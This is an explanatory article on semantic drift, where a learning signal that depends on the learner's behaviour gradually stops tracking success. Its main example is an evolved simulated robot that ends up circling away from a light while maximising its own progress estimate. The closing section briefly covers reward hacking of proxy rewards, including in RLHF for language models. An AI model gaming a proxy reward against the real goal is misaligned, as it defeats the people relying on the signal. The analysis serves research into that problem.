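# Semantic drift in learning systems whose learning signal depends on their own behaviour

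## Learning signals that depend on the learner's own behaviour

In research on learning systems, semantic drift is a gradual change in what a learning signal indicates about success. A learning signal is any quantity that a system uses to decide how to change itself, such as a reward, an error or a measure of internal stability. Drift can occur even when the rule that computes the signal stays the same, because the signal also depends on the system's behaviour, which changes as the system learns. Marieke Rohde and Ezequiel Di Paolo gave the problem this name in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation* (2006), following experiments with a simulated robot that seeks lights.

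A simple imaginary robot illustrates the problem. It has two wheels and a turret carrying a narrow light sensor that reads only on or off. Its task is to drive up to a lamp. The sensor cannot measure distance, but the turret swings steadily from side to side through 90 degrees, and the lamp fills more of that arc when it is closer. A round lamp 20 centimetres across spans about 6 degrees from two metres away and about 23 degrees from half a metre, so the sensor is on for roughly 6 per cent of each swing at two metres and about a quarter of it at half a metre. The robot can compute this fraction without outside help, and it works as a decent progress score.

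The robot now learns by keeping any small change in its movements that raises the score. Driving towards the lamp raises it, and so does narrowing the turret's swing, as long as the swing stays centred on the lamp. At two metres, halving the swing to 45 degrees doubles the score, and a swing of 5 degrees keeps the sensor on all the time, so the robot gets a perfect score while still two metres from the lamp. The scoring rule and the sensor are unchanged, but the score tracked distance only because the turret swung through a fixed angle, and learning changed that angle.

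### Signals from outside and inside the agent

An experimenter could also score the same robot by measuring its distance from the light. Rohde and Di Paolo use both kinds of quantity. One is d(t), the true distance between the robot and the light at time t, which the experimenters read directly from the simulation. The other is E(t), an estimate that the robot's own neural network produces from two on/off light sensors.

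Both d(t) and E(t) depend on behaviour, since d(t) rises whenever the robot drives away. But behaviour can affect d(t) only by changing the distance, whereas it can also affect E(t) by changing how the light falls on the sensors at a given distance. This additional effect allows the estimate to diverge from the quantity it estimates.

A signal measured from outside can still be a bad one. An experimenter who scored speed, hoping that fast robots would arrive sooner, might end up with a robot that races in circles. The signal d(t) is good because it measures distance, which is what the task is about. Outside a laboratory, though, there is usually nobody to measure that distance. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, in a robotics textbook that Rohde and Di Paolo quote, hold that an autonomous agent needs its own way of judging what is good for it. That judgment has to rely on what the agent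 can sense.

### The sensorimotor loop

An agent's actions change what it senses, and what it senses changes what it does next, in a cycle called the sensorimotor loop. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll described this cycle in animals in the first half of the twentieth century and called it the "function-circle". *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2015) models it as four linked processes: the world, the sensors, the agent's internal state and the actuators (motors or muscles). At each step, the world determines the sensor readings, perhaps with some noise. The readings and the agent's previous state determine its new state, which determines what the actuators do. The actuators help determine the next state of the world.

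Ay and Löhr use this scheme to separate an outside observer's view of the world from the agent's own. Two situations that an observer can easily tell apart may be the same for the agent if it can't distinguish them through its sensing and acting. A score computed inside the agent can only reflect differences that the agent can detect, and it can detect some of those only over time, by moving.

*Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007) describes work by Charles Lenay and colleagues in which blindfolded people wore a light detector on one forefinger and felt a touch on the skin whenever it caught the light from a lamp. When their wrist movement was restricted, they could find only the lamp's general direction, but with a free wrist they could also learn to perceive its distance. The detector gave the same on/off signal in both conditions, so the sense of distance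 came from how people moved it.

Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a small wheeled robot that has to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay close to it, although its infrared readings near a wall and near a cylinder largely overlap. The successful robots follow a few simple rules, including turning left when the right-hand sensors are active and right when the left-hand ones are. Near a cylinder, a left turn soon produces readings that trigger a right turn, so the robot stays close, whereas near a wall one left turn leads to another until the robot moves away. Nolfi notes that small differences in how the robot turns can add up and ruin this behaviour, even though the sensors and objects are the same.

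### Circular causality and value systems

Circular causality is a relation in which two processes each shape the other. For example, when two people walking side by side each adjust to the other's pace, neither sets the pace alone. In semantic drift, the two processes are the learner's behaviour and the learning signal. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, instead call this two-way pattern "continuous reciprocal causation" and use "circular causality" mostly for the relation between a whole system and its parts.

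The sensorimotor loop runs with every movement, and learning adds a slower loop on top of it. In the slower loop, as Di Paolo and colleagues describe it, the signal changes behaviour, the new behaviour changes what the signal means, and the signal with its new meaning changes behaviour further. Nolfi's robot could not do its job without a loop, so a loop is not in itself a defect. The philosopher Michael Wheeler's definition of reciprocal causation, which Vernon and colleagues quote, includes a condition that bears more directly on drift, namely that what each component contributes may change radically over time. The swing of the turret helps make the imaginary robot's score a measure of distance, and learning changes that contribution.

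Some robot designs and some theories of the brain include a value system, a dedicated part that assesses how well things are going and uses that assessment to steer learning. Its output is a value signal. A correction from a human teacher is also a learning signal, but it is not a value signal because no part of the agent produces it. Rohde and Di Paolo take the term from Gerald Edelman's theory of how the brain organises itself, and they use an example from that literature, a value system for reaching. This system becomes active when the hand comes close to the target, and the connections that took part in the movement then grow stronger. An animal with such a system does not need an exact built-in programme for its arm, and it can cope if the arm is a little longer or heavier than usual.

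The drawback is that the rest of the system has no independent standard for what counts as good and follows the value signal alone. In the reaching example, the value system might register "close to the target" whenever the hand appeared in the centre of the visual field. That would work as long as the eyes stayed on the target. But if learning could also redirect the eyes, looking at one's own hand would count as a successful reach.

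### What a signal means, and how the meaning drifts

Here, the meaning of a signal is what it indicates about success at the task, given how the agent currently behaves. The agent doesn't need to understand the signal for it to have a meaning in this sense. One could find the meaning by holding the behaviour fixed, recording the signal and the true degree of success on many occasions, and comparing the two. For the imaginary robot with a 90-degree swing, a score of one quarter indicates that the lamp is about half a metre away, while with a 45-degree swing the same score indicates about one metre.

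Di Paolo and colleagues use a broader notion of semantic drift. They belong to the enactive school in cognitive science, which holds that organisms generate meaning through their own activity, and they define value by how a situation affects the survival of a fragile, self-sustaining process such as a living body. For them, semantic drift happens when any local mechanism gradually stops being about what it was originally about because the larger system around it has changed. They discuss a patient who takes rising doses of a drug until the body depends on it, and a dose that would kill most people becomes necessary for survival. The narrower sense of drift, which concerns learning signals, does not depend on accepting the enactive view of life or mind.

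Learning changed the relation between the turret robot's score and success, which was the reason for using the score. The scoring rule itself did not drift, since the score still measures the share of time that the sensor is on. The distinction matters in practice because a test before learning would have found nothing wrong, as the score follows distance well with the original swing. The same test would probably have exposed a measure that was poor from the start.

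This kind of drift can occur only if the signal depends on some feature of behaviour and learning can change that feature. Both conditions are easier to meet by accident than one might think. An engineer might try to prevent drift by locking the turret's swing at 90 degrees and letting learning adjust only the wheels, but the robot could still learn to keep the sensor on the lamp by turning its whole body against the turret.

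The term "semantic drift" has other uses, which are separate topics. Linguists use it for changes in a word's meaning. *AETAS* (2025), a computational study of legal history, tracks the word "transportation", which once meant the punishment of shipping convicts overseas. The word occurs 2,283 times in the study's texts from the 1750s but only 3 times in those from the 1900s, which suggests that the penal sense disappeared.

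In language processing, semantic drift can mean that errors build up in a growing word list. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, work with programs that start from a few example words, find the contexts in which those words occur, use the contexts to collect more words, and repeat. A list of women's first names may start to collect flower names once it includes Iris and Rose. This process is also a feedback loop, since each round builds on the results of the last, but no agent senses the consequences of its own actions.

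*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) notes that "semantic drift" has various meanings and uses it for a language model's shift from correct to incorrect facts as it generates a long text. The model is not learning while it writes, so the meaning of its learning signal cannot change.

### Evolutionary robotics

Rohde and Di Paolo studied drift with the methods of evolutionary robotics, a field that designs robot controllers by repeated variation and selection rather than by hand. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, describes the usual procedure. It begins with a population of random codes, each of which specifies a controller or some part of a robot's body. A computer builds the robot that each code describes, often only in simulation, lets it act in its environment for a while, and computes a score, called fitness, from what it does. In Nolfi's experiment,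 fitness was the time spent close to the cylinder. Robots with high fitness become the parents of the next generation (selection). The computer copies their codes with small random changes (mutation), sometimes after mixing the codes of two parents. The cycle repeats until it reaches some limit on time or quality. Populations can be small; Rohde and Di Paolo used populations of 30 and bred from the best third. Fitness is itself a learning signal of the outside kind. It guides how the population changes from one generation to the next, and the individual robot normally has no access to it.

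The controllers are usually artificial neural networks, which can take raw sensor readings and turn them into motor commands with little prior design. Rohde and Di Paolo used a type known as the continuous-time recurrent neural network. "Recurrent" means that connections may run in loops, so that past activity can influence present activity. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ that changes according to

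τᵢ · daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(aⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

The first term on the right makes the activation fade when nothing sustains it. The sum adds the output of every connected neuron j, multiplied by the connection strength wᵢⱼ. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps each output between 0 and 1, and the bias bⱼ shifts the point at which neuron j becomes active. The term Iᵢ is input from the sensors, and the time constant τᵢ sets how slowly neuron i responds. Evolution determines the strengths, biases and time constants, and in some experiments it also determines which connections exist.

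The method is attractive for studying learning signals because the experimenter specifies what the robot should achieve but not how. Di Paolo and colleagues value this because evolution may find mechanisms that a designer would not have thought of. An engineer who builds a progress estimator by hand largely chooses whether it depends on the robot's behaviour, but an evolved estimator can use any available regularity, including regularities in the robot's own movements.

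The method also limits what one can conclude. Evolution readily exploits quirks of a simulation that a physical robot would not share. *Evolutionary Robotics* states that a result that occurs only once supports no conclusion beyond "it is possible to obtain this result". Rohde and Di Paolo claim little more than that. They write that their model illustrates a conceptual argument and does not aim to reproduce actual brain structures.

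## Semantic drift in an evolved light-seeking robot

Some groups of cells in the brain stem and the limbic system become active at important moments and alter connections in the cortex. Edelman and others regard these cells as value systems. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that such cells exist, but ask whether a part of a nervous system judges success just because its activity rises and falls with success, and whether such a part could safely steer learning.

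The researchers evolved a simulated robot in which one neuron had to track how well the robot was doing. At first this neuron had no effect on anything else, which let them study where its accuracy came from. Then they used its output to control how the robot's behaviour changed.

Rohde and Di Paolo were also continuing an older argument that learning does not require a separate learning module. Yamauchi and Beer, and later Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, had shown this by evolving networks that changed their behaviour with experience even though their connection strengths stayed fixed. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that brains might still contain such a module.

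### The robot and its fitness score

The robot is a disc 4 units across, with two wheels and two light sensors fixed to its body. One sensor points 60 degrees left of straight ahead and the other 60 degrees right, each with up to 2.5 degrees of random error in its direction. Each sensor has a half-circle field of view and reads 1 if the light is in that field, at any distance, and 0 otherwise. The two fields overlap in a 60-degree wedge straight ahead and leave a 60-degree gap behind. At any moment, the two readings show only whether the light is ahead, to the left, to the right, or else behind or absent.

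Two output neurons controlled each wheel, one pushing it forwards and the other backwards. A fifth output neuron produced the estimate E(t). The evolved network could have up to five hidden neurons between the sensors and the outputs, but output neurons could not have outgoing connections, so E(t) could not influence the robot's movement.

In each trial the robot meets four to six lights, one after another, each at a random angle and 40 to 120 units away. A trial lasts 3,000 to 4,000 time steps, after an initial 20 to 120 steps of darkness. A robot usually gets closer to its first light as time passes, so if every trial began in the same way, a neuron whose activity simply rose at a steady rate could appear to estimate distance well. The dark period is there to expose such neurons.

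The fitness of a robot in one trial is

F = F_D · F_E + 0.001 · F_D

where F_D rates light seeking and F_E rates the accuracy of the estimate. Because the main term is a product, neither ability is worth much alone. A robot with F_D = 0.6 and a useless estimate (F_E = 0) gets 0.0006, while the same robot with F_E = 0.4 gets about 0.24. The small second term helps evolution to get started. In a random population hardly any robot both finds lights and estimates its progress, so without this term almost every robot would score zero and selection would have nothing to work on.

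The score for light seeking is

F_D = (1 − M²) · (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ max(0, 1 − d(t)/d(t₀)) dt

Here T is the length of the trial and d(t₀) is the robot's distance from the current light when that light appeared. The robot scores 0 while it is at least that far away, 0.5 when it has halved the distance, and 1 at the light itself. F_D is the average of these scores over the trial, reduced by a penalty for turning constantly in one direction, which M measures. Even a robot that spun on the spot with its wheels at full speed in opposite directions would have an M of only 0.25 and lose about 6 per cent of its score, so circling a light reduces F_D very little.

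The score for the estimate is more complicated:

F_E = √[ max(0, 1 − e(E, d)/e(d̄, d)) · max(0, 1 − e(Ė, ḋ)/e(0, ḋ)) ]

The function e(x, y) adds up the squared differences between x and y over the trial. Here d must mean closeness on a scale from 0 to 1, not raw distance, because E is supposed to be high when the robot is near the light. The first factor compares E with a constant baseline, the trial's average closeness d̄. It equals 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one no better than the baseline. The second factor makes the same comparison for changes in closeness, averaged over 250 time steps, with a baseline of no change. A good estimate must therefore get both the level and the trend right.

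Each robot went through six trials. The worst trial counted most, and each successively better trial counted half as much as the one before. The worst trial therefore made up just over half of the total weight and the best less than 2 per cent, so a robot could not succeed through luck with a few easy lights.

### How the evolved robot estimates its distance

Rohde and Di Paolo analyse one robot in detail. They chose it because it is simple and because it uses the strategy that evolved most often. It has no hidden neurons, no recurrent connections and no slow neurons, so it has practically no memory, and its estimate depends almost entirely on what the two sensors read at that moment. The left sensor excites the estimator neuron and the right sensor inhibits it. The two sensors can be on or off in four combinations:

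| Sensors on | Position of the light | Movement | Estimate E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Behind, or no light | Slowly forwards, turning slightly right | About 0 |
| Right only | To the right | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 |
| Both | Ahead | Almost straight, drifting slightly right | About 0.5 |
| Left only | To the left | Turn to the left | About 0.8 |

When this robot seeks lights, E tracks its true closeness to them very well, in both level and trend. But the rule for E makes little sense when considered apart from the robot's behaviour. A light just to the robot's right gives an estimate of 0, while one 100 units away on its left gives 0.8.

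The robot's movement explains this. When a new light appears on its right, the robot turns right, and the light moves left across its field of view until both sensors detect it. The robot then drives almost straight ahead. Because it drifts slightly to the right, the light keeps moving left and eventually leaves the right sensor's field. With only the left sensor on, the robot turns left, which brings the light back in front. It repeats this until it reaches the light, so its path is a series of nearly straight segments joined by short left turns. Once the light is beside it, the robot circles anticlockwise with only the left sensor on.

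The left sensor comes on when the search ends and then stays on. While it is off, the robot has not yet found the light and is usually still far away, so an estimate of 0 is about right. If both sensors are on, the robot is heading for the light. If only the left sensor has been on for a long time, the robot has arrived.

The estimate can show gradual progress even though the neuron has only three output levels. Forward movement shifts a nearby object across the field of view faster than a distant one. The straight pieces therefore become shorter as the robot approaches, and it spends a growing share of its time with only the left sensor on. E averages 0.6 if both sensors are on for two thirds of the time, and 0.7 if they are both on for one third.

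A mirror-image robot would find lights just as well by approaching from the other side and circling clockwise. With the same estimator, its E would stay around 0.5 during the approach and drop to 0 on arrival. What E indicates therefore depends on both the estimator's wiring and which way the robot turns.

At one point in the example trial, the light happens to jump to the robot's left. The true closeness drops to 0, but E is high straight away. Rohde and Di Paolo allow that one could call this an unavoidable error, given such poor sensors. They prefer to see E as the better measure of performance, because it expresses the robot's "justified optimism" that it will soon reach the light. They have a point, since a learner may have more use for a measure of its prospects than for a measure of distance. But the optimism is justified only as long as the robot reliably turns towards a light on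 its left.

Specifying a good estimate was also hard. The experimenters revised F_E many times, and even with the final version, selection sometimes replaced estimators they considered good with cruder ones.

### The estimate takes over from fitness

In the next experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo used the robot's own estimate, E, in place of the fitness score. They froze the estimator and let only the strengths of the three connections from sensors to motors evolve. Selection now favoured whatever behaviour produced a high E. They intended this setup as a counterpart to learning under a value signal in Edelman's theory.

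The robot soon got worse at seeking light, although its connection strengths had changed only slightly. After 50 generations it avoided the light, moving around it in what Di Paolo and colleagues describe as a large circle. The experimenters still recorded F_D and F_E, which no longer affected selection, and both fell. The fall in F_E is the most direct evidence of semantic drift, because F_E measures how closely the estimate E follows the true value, and the rule that computes E from the sensors had not changed.

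The positions of the sensors explain why a large circle scores so well. The robot gets the top estimate of 0.8 when the light is in the left sensor's field alone, between 30 and 150 degrees to the left of its heading. If the light is less than 90 degrees to the left, the robot gets closer as it drives. At 90 degrees its distance stays the same, and beyond 90 degrees it moves away. E is 0.8 in all of these cases. Only the reading with both sensors on, when the light is within 30 degrees of straight ahead, guarantees that the robot is getting closer, and it gives just 0.5. The original robot therefore lowered its score with every straight piece of its approach. A robot that puts the light on its left at once and keeps it there gets 0.8 from then on, at any distance.

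Given these angles, the drift probably went roughly like this:

1. At the start, the left sensor is on alone for long spells only when the robot is circling close to the light. A sustained high E indicates arrival.
2. A mutation alters a connection so that the robot is a little slow to turn back towards the light. The light stays on its left for longer during the approach, and the average E rises.
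3. Selection keeps the mutation because E has risen, although the robot now takes a less direct path.
4. High values of E now also occur further from the light, so they are weaker evidence of closeness.
5. More mutations of the same kind raise E again, and no robot loses anything by staying away. In the end a high E indicates only that the light is somewhere to the left.

These steps are the slow loop between signal and behaviour in practice, but selection always favoured a high E, regardless of what E indicated. Apart from random variation between trials, a given set of three connection strengths would have produced the same average E in the first generation as in the fiftieth. What changed was how well selecting for a high E promoted light seeking. The estimator's wiring and the directions of the sensors were enough to predict trouble before the experiment began. Di Paolo and colleagues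 concede this in their later chapter, where they call the deterioration "hardly surprising" given how the value system works.

How much of the decline was due to selection on E is less clear, because random changes to the steering of a good light seeker would also tend to make it worse. Rohde and Di Paolo don't report a run in which the same three connections mutated without selection, which would have shown how fast light seeking and estimation declined by chance. The robot ended up moving in a large circle with the light on the left, as a high E requires. This suggests that selection mattered, and it is stronger evidence than the speed of the decline.

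### Letting the estimate influence movement

A neuron that tracks success without evaluating it may have another function. To explore this, Rohde and Di Paolo evolved robots in which the estimator could send connections to other neurons. Most often, the estimator evolved an excitatory connection to itself, which improved the estimate but not the light seeking. The estimate presumably improved because a neuron that excites itself retains a trace of its recent activity, and an average over the recent past follows distance better than a single reading does.

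In some robots that used the familiar strategy, light seeking depended heavily on the estimator neuron, which acted as a simple relay for the right sensor. Its activity was high when that sensor was off and low when the sensor was on, and the network used this inverted signal to help trigger left turns whenever the light left the sensor's field.

A neuroscientist studying such a robot could easily misinterpret the neuron's role. The neuron's activity would rise as the robot approached the light, and disabling the neuron would stop the robot from finding lights. Both results would fit the theory that the neuron evaluates progress and the robot acts on that evaluation. Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that a match between neural activity and a meaningful quantity "may well be plainly accidental". In their robots the match was not entirely accidental, because the fitness score rewarded it. But the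 neuron helped to steer the robot by relaying a sensor reading, and whether its activity matched the robot's progress made no difference to the steering.

### Fixed and changing behaviour

Robots that evolved both to reach lights and to estimate distance were clearly worse at reaching lights than robots that evolved only to reach them. Rohde and Di Paolo suspected that the movements that make distance easy to estimate are not the ones that get a robot to the light fastest. To test this, they evolved distance estimators for robots that were already good at seeking lights. In one condition the robot's steering stayed fixed, and in the other it kept evolving with the estimator. They expected the second condition to produce better robots, because evolution could adapt the steering to make distance easier to estimate.

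Instead, both F_D and F_E were higher on average when the steering was fixed. The result for F_D is not very informative, since fixing the steering of a good light seeker also preserves its skill. The result for F_E is more informative, because evolution could have made the steering more helpful to the estimator, yet the estimates were worse when the steering evolved too. In the 2,000-generation example runs, the scores fluctuate much more when both parts evolve, and good solutions repeatedly break down.

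Rohde and Di Paolo infer that an accurate estimate is very sensitive to small changes in behaviour and can improve beyond a certain level only if behaviour stays completely fixed. They think this sensitivity also explains why light seeking collapsed so fast once the estimate guided selection. Another possibility is that the mutations were too large. Each had a magnitude of 0.7, although the individual values in the code run only from 0 to 1. With smaller mutations, the estimator might have kept up with the steering. Rohde and Di Paolo do not vary the mutation size, and they report neither the averages nor the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the difference was.

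One light seeker was an exception. Its strategy did not seem to allow any estimation of performance, even though its behaviour was fixed. Stable behaviour is therefore not enough if it is the wrong kind for the estimator. A learner also can't freeze its behaviour, because the purpose of a learning signal is to change that behaviour.

### Is an embodied value system a contradiction?

Rohde and Di Paolo draw the sweeping conclusion from these results that an "embodied value system" is a *contradictio in adjecto*, a contradiction between a noun and its adjective, as in "square circle".

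They argue that a structure can't be both embodied and a value system. An embodied structure is part of the sensorimotor loop, and its activity has meaning only in the context of how the body moves. A value system is supposed to be a separate structure whose evaluations determine how the rest of the agent is rewired. Its standard of evaluation must therefore stay valid as the agent changes. But if that standard depends on how the body moves, the rewiring will undermine it by changing those movements.

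According to the authors, a value system kept out of the loop would need either "magic meaning sensors" that detect success whatever the body does, or a master value system to regulate the ordinary ones. They accept that an engineer can make a robot rigid enough to keep a signal's meaning fixed, and cite one built by Verschure and colleagues in the 1990s. They doubt that a living body could do the same, because its material is constantly changing and it would have to exempt one part from development. Even a perfectly protected value system could not generate new values in situations that the animal's ancestors never met.

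Rohde and Di Paolo object to treating any of the brain structures that neuroscientists call value systems as the place where meaning is generated. They do not deny that these structures exist or that they matter for adaptation.

The admission about Verschure's robot makes it hard to take the contradiction literally, because that robot had a body, acted in the world and had a value system that worked. If that value system was not truly embodied because the design protected it, then "embodied" means something like "dependent on behaviour that learning can change", and learning can disrupt such a system almost by definition.

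The light-seeking robot suggests a counterexample. Suppose learning could change only the robot's overall speed, by the same proportion for both wheels. Its path would stay much the same, and so would the sequence of search, approach and circling that gives E its meaning. A faster robot would spend less of each trial searching and approaching, so its average E would be higher. Selection on E would therefore make it a better light seeker, until it became too fast for its neurons to respond in time. The estimator would be just as embodied as before, but it would guide learning well because learning could not change the features of behaviour it relies on.

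Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, write that value systems "have been effectively used in robotic systems to shape behavior". Many of these robots use models of the brain's dopamine system to reinforce behaviour that leads to rewards. Their success shows that a robot can make good use of a value system, at least under some conditions. It doesn't rule out drift, since the tasks may have left little room for it.

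### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment is limited as evidence for a general problem, partly because it relies on a single robot. One example can prove that a neuron may track success accurately and still be a very poor guide for learning, but not that every such neuron would fail. That is still a useful warning to anyone who infers a value system from recordings. The robot was also chosen for its unusual simplicity, and the method favoured simple networks from the start, since a random code had only a 30 per cent chance of including any given hidden neuron and a 40 per cent chance of including any given connection.

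A more complex estimator might still work when the robot's path changes. With some memory and information about the robot's motor commands, a network could in principle work out distance from the robot's speed and how quickly the light moves across its field of view. This estimate would still depend on the robot's movement, but would account for it. Hidden neurons could have supplied the memory and motor information, but the chosen robot had no hidden neurons, so its estimator could not correct for changes in steering.

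The drift experiment also required the estimator to do something it had not evolved to do, which was to compare robots that steered differently and pick out the better ones. F_E had tested it only on its own robot, which always used the same strategy, and had rewarded it for tracking the robot's closeness to the light from moment to moment. An estimator can do this very well and still fail to rank different robots correctly. A fairer test would expose each estimator to several altered versions of the robot's steering during its evolution, reward it for ranking them correctly, and only then use it to guide further change. If those estimators also drifted, the general claim would be much stronger.

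Defenders of value systems could argue that evolution has already selected for reliable value signals, because animals whose signals misled them as they learned would have left fewer descendants. Rohde and Di Paolo are wary of this argument and borrow the psychologist Julie Rutkowska's phrase for it, "buck passing to evolution". They are right that an appeal to evolution does not explain how a signal stays reliable. But it does give a reason to expect real value systems to be more robust than an estimator that had never been exposed to a change in behaviour.

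Selection over generations is also an imperfect substitute for learning. If the population size remained at 30, the 50 generations included about 1,500 robots, and selection compared them by their performance over whole trials. An animal has one nervous system, and in Edelman's theory learning strengthens the particular connections involved when the value signal rose. Such a rule might drift more slowly or more quickly, or settle on a different behaviour.

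The robot had little need to learn, because it was already good at seeking lights and its body and surroundings had not changed. Further change could make it much worse but not much better. An animal with a growing arm, by contrast, will get worse at reaching if it does not adapt. Rohde and Di Paolo recognise this limitation of the task and write that a crucial change for future experiments would be a task that requires long-term adaptation.

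In the later chapter, Di Paolo and colleagues conclude more cautiously that value system designs "are not guaranteed to work without taking on board further premises". The experiment does support this. Anyone who proposes that a value system guides learning now needs to explain what keeps its signal tied to success while behaviour changes.

### The wider definition and later work

The chapter, which appeared in its final form in 2010, also extends the idea of semantic drift to mechanisms that play no part in guiding learning. In the 2006 paper, drift happens to a value system, and the evidence for it is that light seeking no longer gets the highest score.

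Under the wider definition, a change of meaning need not be a failure. Di Paolo and colleagues discuss the work of Paul Bach-y-Rita, who in the 1960s converted images from a head-mounted camera into patterns of touch on the skin. Blind people learned to perceive their surroundings visually through these patterns. Touch receptors that had signalled contact with the skin now also conveyed patterns of light, which helped the wearer. Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that any built-in value mechanism could have assigned this new meaning to a tickle on the skin. In the robot, by contrast, the change was plainly for the worse, because the experimenters could judge it by an independent standard, the robot's distance from the light.

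A living organism has no experimenter to supply the standard, so the authors take the standard to be the organism's own survival. They support this with a thought experiment. If a built-in module alone determined what is valuable to an animal, a mutation in the module could make poison good for it. They find this absurd because the poison would still kill the animal. The substance could become good for the animal only if the whole organism changed in a way that let it thrive on the substance.

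A defender of value systems can accept that the mutant module would produce a positive signal in response to poison, that the signal would be wrong, and that the animal would die. The robot's estimate is wrong in a similar way when it stays at 0.8 while the robot circles far from the light. The argument works against equating the module's output with the animal's good, but it has less force if the output is treated as a fallible indicator of that good. Rohde and Di Paolo anticipate the reply that "value" can mean either the good or its indicator. They reject this as a reading of Edelman, who writes that general information about which stimuli will be significant is built into the system. But built-in information can be incomplete or go out of date, and a theory of value signals can allow for that.

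Di Paolo and colleagues propose that values arise from the activity of the whole organism, and they illustrate this with an older robot whose neurons adjust their connections to keep their own activity stable. Froese, a later critic from within the enactive school, questions how much this changes. *Irruption Theory* (Froese, 2023) points out that their chapter still identifies value with a feature of the physical system and differs from its opponents mainly in choosing a global feature over a local one. Froese is concerned with how an agent's motivations could make a difference to its behaviour and does not discuss semantic drift. But the criticism also applies to drift, because a property of the whole system can lose its connection with success at a task too. Moving value from a module to the whole organism therefore does not by itself prevent drift.

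Rohde returns to value systems in the fifth chapter of *Enaction, Embodiment, Evolutionary Robotics* (2010), a book that defends minimal simulation models as a way of studying the mind. No independent replication of the 2006 experiments seems to have appeared. One would not be difficult by present standards, since the networks are tiny and the paper gives the equations and most of the settings. A new version could also include the missing comparisons: mutation without selection, estimators that evolve under varied steering, and a robot that would benefit from learning.

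## A formal account of how the signal's meaning changes

After 50 generations of selection on its own estimate, the light-seeking robot circled at a distance from its lamp, although the wiring that produced the estimate had not changed. Selection had changed how often each sensor reading occurred and how close the robot was to the lamp when it got that reading. We can use a little algebra to separate these two effects and measure each one.

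### Splitting a change in performance

Suppose an agent moves between several sensory conditions, such as "light on the left sensor only". For a behaviour π, let p_π(o) be the share of time the agent spends in condition o, and let m_π(o) be its average performance at the task during that time. Its overall performance is then

J(π) = Σₒ p_π(o) · m_π(o)

The learning signal has a fixed level s(o) in each condition o. The value m_π(o) is what condition o indicates about success while the agent follows policy π.

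Now let learning change the behaviour from π₀ to π₁, and write p₀, m₀, p₁ and m₁ for the corresponding quantities. Adding and subtracting Σ p₁m₀ in the difference between the two performances gives

J(π₁) − J(π₀) = Σₒ (p₁(o) − p₀(o)) · m₀(o) + Σₒ p₁(o) · (m₁(o) − m₀(o))

The first sum, the occupancy term, is the change in performance that would have occurred if the agent had redistributed its time but every condition had kept its old meaning. The second sum, the meaning term, is semantic drift.

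The average signal, Σ p_π(o)·s(o), changes only by Σ (p₁ − p₀)·s, because the levels s(o) are fixed. This change has no counterpart to the meaning term, so a learner that follows the signal alone gets no feedback about drift.

The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the signal levels, which come from the light-seeking robot.

| Sensors on | Signal | Share of time before | Performance before | Share of time after | Performance after |
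|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0 | – |

Learning raises the average signal from 0.52 to 0.785, while performance falls from 0.58 to 0.205. The occupancy term is 0.55 × 0.9 − 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.30, and the meaning term is 0.95 × (−0.7) + 0.05 × (−0.2) = −0.675. Their sum is the change in performance, −0.375. An observer who had measured the meanings only before learning would have seen the agent spend more time in its best condition and predicted a performance of 0.88. The order of the conditions has also reversed, so the agent now performs slightly better with both sensors on than with the left one alone, but the signal is still higher with the left alone.

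Another valid split weights the change in meaning by the old shares of time and the change in shares by the new meanings. If performance with neither sensor on stayed at 0.1, this would give −0.36 for meaning and −0.015 for occupancy. Drift accounts for most of the damage under either split, but the amount attributed to it differs. The split used here suits someone who checks a signal before learning starts and wants to know how wrong that check will later be.

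The result also depends on how finely one divides the conditions. "Light on the left only" covers a lamp 5 units away and a lamp 100 units away. If g(w) is the performance in state w of the world, then

m_π(o) = Σ_w P_π(w | o) · g(w)

where P_π(w | o) is the probability of that state given the sensory condition. The function g stays fixed, and behaviour changes only the mixture of states behind each reading. An observer who recorded the exact distance as part of each condition would find no change of meaning at all, only a change in how often each distance occurred. The robot can't do this, because its sensors do not measure distance. Drift is therefore relative to the distinctions that the signal makes.

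### Other ways for a signal to fail

A signal that was wrong from the start can also rise while performance falls, but in that case the meaning term may be zero. If the estimator had given 0.8 with neither sensor on and 0 with the left sensor on, learning would have moved the robot into its worst condition, and the loss would have appeared in the occupancy term.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, draw a similar line for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in reward but does badly at the real goal. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by some base policy (a rule for choosing actions). Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars influence the traffic around them.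 Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. The invented example meets both parts of the definition. Before learning, signal and performance have a time-weighted correlation of 0.99 across the three conditions, and performance ends up below where it began.

A change in the environment alters the signal's meaning even if the system's behaviour stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction program that learned from summer data and is then used on snowy roads. Restoring the old behaviour is a useful test for drift, because it brings back the old meaning only if the system's behaviour caused the change. The test can miss drift when the behaviour has had a lasting effect, as when a recommendation system has changed its users'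 tastes.

The evaluation rule may change too, so that the same condition produces a different signal. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyses a 2026 case in which a function computes extra reward from a language model's internal representation of a text. If the representation comes from the model in training, the reward for the same text can shift as the model learns. The shift is at most L times the change in the representation, where L limits how steeply the reward can change with the representation. Taking the representation from a frozen copy of the model eliminates this shift. However, the robot's estimator was also frozen, and the meaning of its signal still drifted.

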